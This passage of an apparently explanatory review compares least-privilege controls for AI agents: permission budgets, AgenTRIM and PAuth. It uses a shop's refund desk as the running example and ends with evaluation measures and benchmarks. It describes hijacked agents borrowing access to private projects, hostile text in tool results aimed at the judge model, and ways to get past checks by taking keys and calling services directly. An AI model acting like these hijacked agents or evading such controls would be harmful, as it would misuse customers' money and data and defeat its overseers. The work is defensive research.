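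The tool interface shows the planner how much more of its budget each option would use and how much is going to unused permissions. The planner can return a permission early to save budget; otherwise, the permission expires automatically.

In the paper's example, a programming agent has to fix a public project whose build fails. The agent already reads comments from strangers, so the charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access adds an outside channel, which raises the charge for reading and writing together to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. An agent that borrowed both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. One that first read the code, then borrowed write access for the last 6 minutes, would use 93, including a small surcharge for the second request.

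These numbers come from a simulation of how the rules work, which assumes that the planner responds to prices. The paper does not establish whether real planners would do the same. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines a similar question using tools that could all do the job. It also examines whether showing the privileges helps beyond an instruction to prefer less privilege.

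The budget limits the total power an agent can borrow over time, even if the planner ignores the prices, as long as the component that keeps the accounts issues every permission. In a second simulation, a hijacked agent borrowed access to eight private projects and held each for 11–18 minutes before its budget ran out. The rule on forbidden combinations, not the budget, stopped it from publishing their contents. Pricing by the minute also works poorly for refunds, which take a second. The paper recommends either forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use, as the refund desk already does for refunds above 200 dollars.

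### AgenTRIM, a new tool list at every step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tools before the agent goes into service, rather than relying on the planner to limit itself. It finds the tools by reading the agent's code, runs each one to see what it does, and rewrites the tool's description. In 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. A model then labels each tool, by default as low-risk if it only reads and high-risk if it changes something.

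At each step, the agent proposes its next calls and a fixed rule decides which tools it gets:

- If all the proposed calls are high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it asked for.
- Otherwise it gets every low-risk tool and no high-risk ones.

A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

At the refund desk, the four endpoints that read data would be low-risk and the other four would be high-risk. Payment would have only the refund tool while issuing a refund. But Verification could read customer profiles at any time, because AgenTRIM treats all reading as harmless by default.

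The rule also bases access on the agent's own request. A hijacked agent that proposes only a refund gets the refund tool, so the second model has to detect that the refund is wrong. That model reads a summary based partly on tool results, which may contain hostile text.

On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than the benchmark's four built-in defences, and agents completed more tasks with it than without any defence. Removing either the second model or the summary of the task's progress let more attacks succeed. The comparisons with newer defences are less certain because Betser and colleagues took those results from the other systems' papers. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and cost twice as much.

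### PAuth, permission for one task

PAuth narrows access further, to the exact calls that a task implies. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an OAuth permission to transfer money doesn't limit the amount or the recipient. Adding a spending limit doesn't solve this, because an agent told to pay 100 dollars under a 500-dollar limit could still pay 499.

In PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and the system sends it to every service involved. Each service has its own language model translate the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the part that determines the call to that service, which the paper calls a *slice*. Suppose an employee writes, "If order 1182 has come back, refund it in full to the original card." The payment service's slice could be:

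```
order = read_order("1182")
require order.delivery_status == "returned"
issue_refund("1182", order.card_token, order.total)
```

The payment service must also verify that the total is 90 dollars, so the order service signs its answer together with a record of the request that produced it. The payment agent passes on this signed answer but can't alter it. If the agent requests 91 dollars or a different card, the call doesn't match the slice, and the payment service refers it to the employee.

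Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that departed from the tasks. Some calls changed an amount or a recipient, while others used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. It let all 100 tasks run without extra questions when the researchers had written out every detail, but only 71 when they kept the original wording. The other 29 included requests like "add her to the necessary channels", which don't specify the channels. Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model.

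Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always cause an unnecessary question rather than a security breach, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. This argument is convincing for a wrong account number but less so for a missing condition. If the model left out the `require` line, the payment service would refund the coat before the shop got it back. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks and found no such errors, but a shop could hardly check every case.

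PAuth also depends on the task coming from a trusted writer, so at the refund desk the shop has to write it, not the customer. It doesn't stop an agent from repeating an authorised call in another session, so the payment service has to prevent that.

### What a test has to measure

Each of these systems does well by the measures its developers chose. To compare two versions of the refund workflow, the shop would need at least six:

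| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Excess permissions | permissions a sub-agent holds that the least intrusive adequate plan doesn't need |
| False denials | legitimate requests refused, including rare ones |
| Task success | cases with the right outcome and every required step |
| Attack success | attacks that work when the attacker knows the defence and can try again |
| Delay | extra time per case, including time spent waiting for people |
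| Remaining reach | forbidden effects that the controls would still allow |

Excess depends on what the shop counts as necessary. Betser and colleagues measure the share of available tools that an agent uses, and treat a low share as a sign of excess. But opening customer profiles for no reason raises this share, so unnecessary access improves the score. Measuring access against the agent's own plan has a similar flaw. If Verification's plan includes comparing addresses, its 24 pairs contain no excess by that measure, but they are 1.6 times the 15 that the job requires.

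A test of attack success also needs attackers who know how the defence works, change their texts after each failure and target every model in the system, including any that judge requests. The shop should report how many attempts the attackers had.

Remaining reach is the only one of the six that test runs can't establish. Zhou and Zhang point out that a normal run can leave excessive access unused, so the shop has to examine what its controls permit, whether or not any agent has tried it.

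### Equal attack success, different reach

Suppose the shop compares two designs for Payment (the figures are invented). In design A, a gateway holds the key to the payment service, and Payment has a token for one refund of at most 90 dollars on order 1182. In design B, Payment's own program holds a key that can refund any order to any card, and a wrapper inside that program checks each tool call against the same limits. The shop runs 200 attacks that use hostile text to try to make the model request an improper refund.

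| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Payment's scope | 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Most that an attacker could take after gaining control of Payment's program | 90 dollars | 320,000 dollars |

The last figure assumes 4,000 refundable orders worth 80 dollars each. The attack test can't distinguish the designs because every attack went through the tool, where both have the same checks. The number of field-endpoint pairs doesn't distinguish them either.

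Even for attacks like these, zero successes in 200 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The test provides no evidence about an attack that takes the key and contacts the payment service directly.

The shop can find the difference without a model by replacing each sub-agent with a script that requests all 8 endpoints in each of the 5 stages, 40 combinations in total. The refund table permits 8 of them, so the system should refuse the other 32. The script then tries the permitted calls with another customer's order, with an excessive amount, and a second time. Finally, it sends requests directly to the services with every key it can find in the sub-agent's program, a check that Design B fails immediately.

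The script tests only the effects someone thought to list. To catch a service that also passes data to a third party, the shop would have to record outgoing traffic too.

### What current benchmarks cover

AgentDojo, the most common benchmark in this field, measures task success and attack success, and its standard attack texts don't adapt to the defence. Researchers can add a delay measurement. False denials show up only when they make an agent fail a task, and unused permissions don't affect the score.

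Newer benchmarks cover some of these gaps:

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ToolPrivBench | whether agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do |
| FORTIS | excess privilege in the choice of skills and tools, on a five-level scale |
| GrantBox | misuse of privileges under attack |
| Ajar | the privilege that a defence leaves open |
| AuthBench, from the PAuth paper | whether a system permits the calls a task implies and stops others |

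AuthBench tests whether models can write a minimal set of permissions. ToolPrivBench, the set of 544 scenarios from Yang and colleagues, contains no attackers. PAuth's off-task calls are precise, but the researchers wrote them in advance, so they don't show what a determined attacker would try next. Ajar comes closest to measuring what an agent can still reach after its permissions are restricted.

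*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) adds a dataset for measuring authority beyond what the task needs. A program that the agent can't see works out how much authority each proposed action would use. This measures the agent's choices, not what its credentials would have allowed.

Zhou and Zhang want benchmarks to specify what each task permits without prescribing a single plan, so that an agent isn't marked down for finding a less intrusive one. They also want tests that change conditions during a task. For the refund desk, such a test could withdraw a manager's approval while a refund is waiting, or let the payment service time out after it has sent the money. The test would then count the forbidden requests the system blocked, the forbidden requests it carried out, and the permitted plans it wrongly refused.
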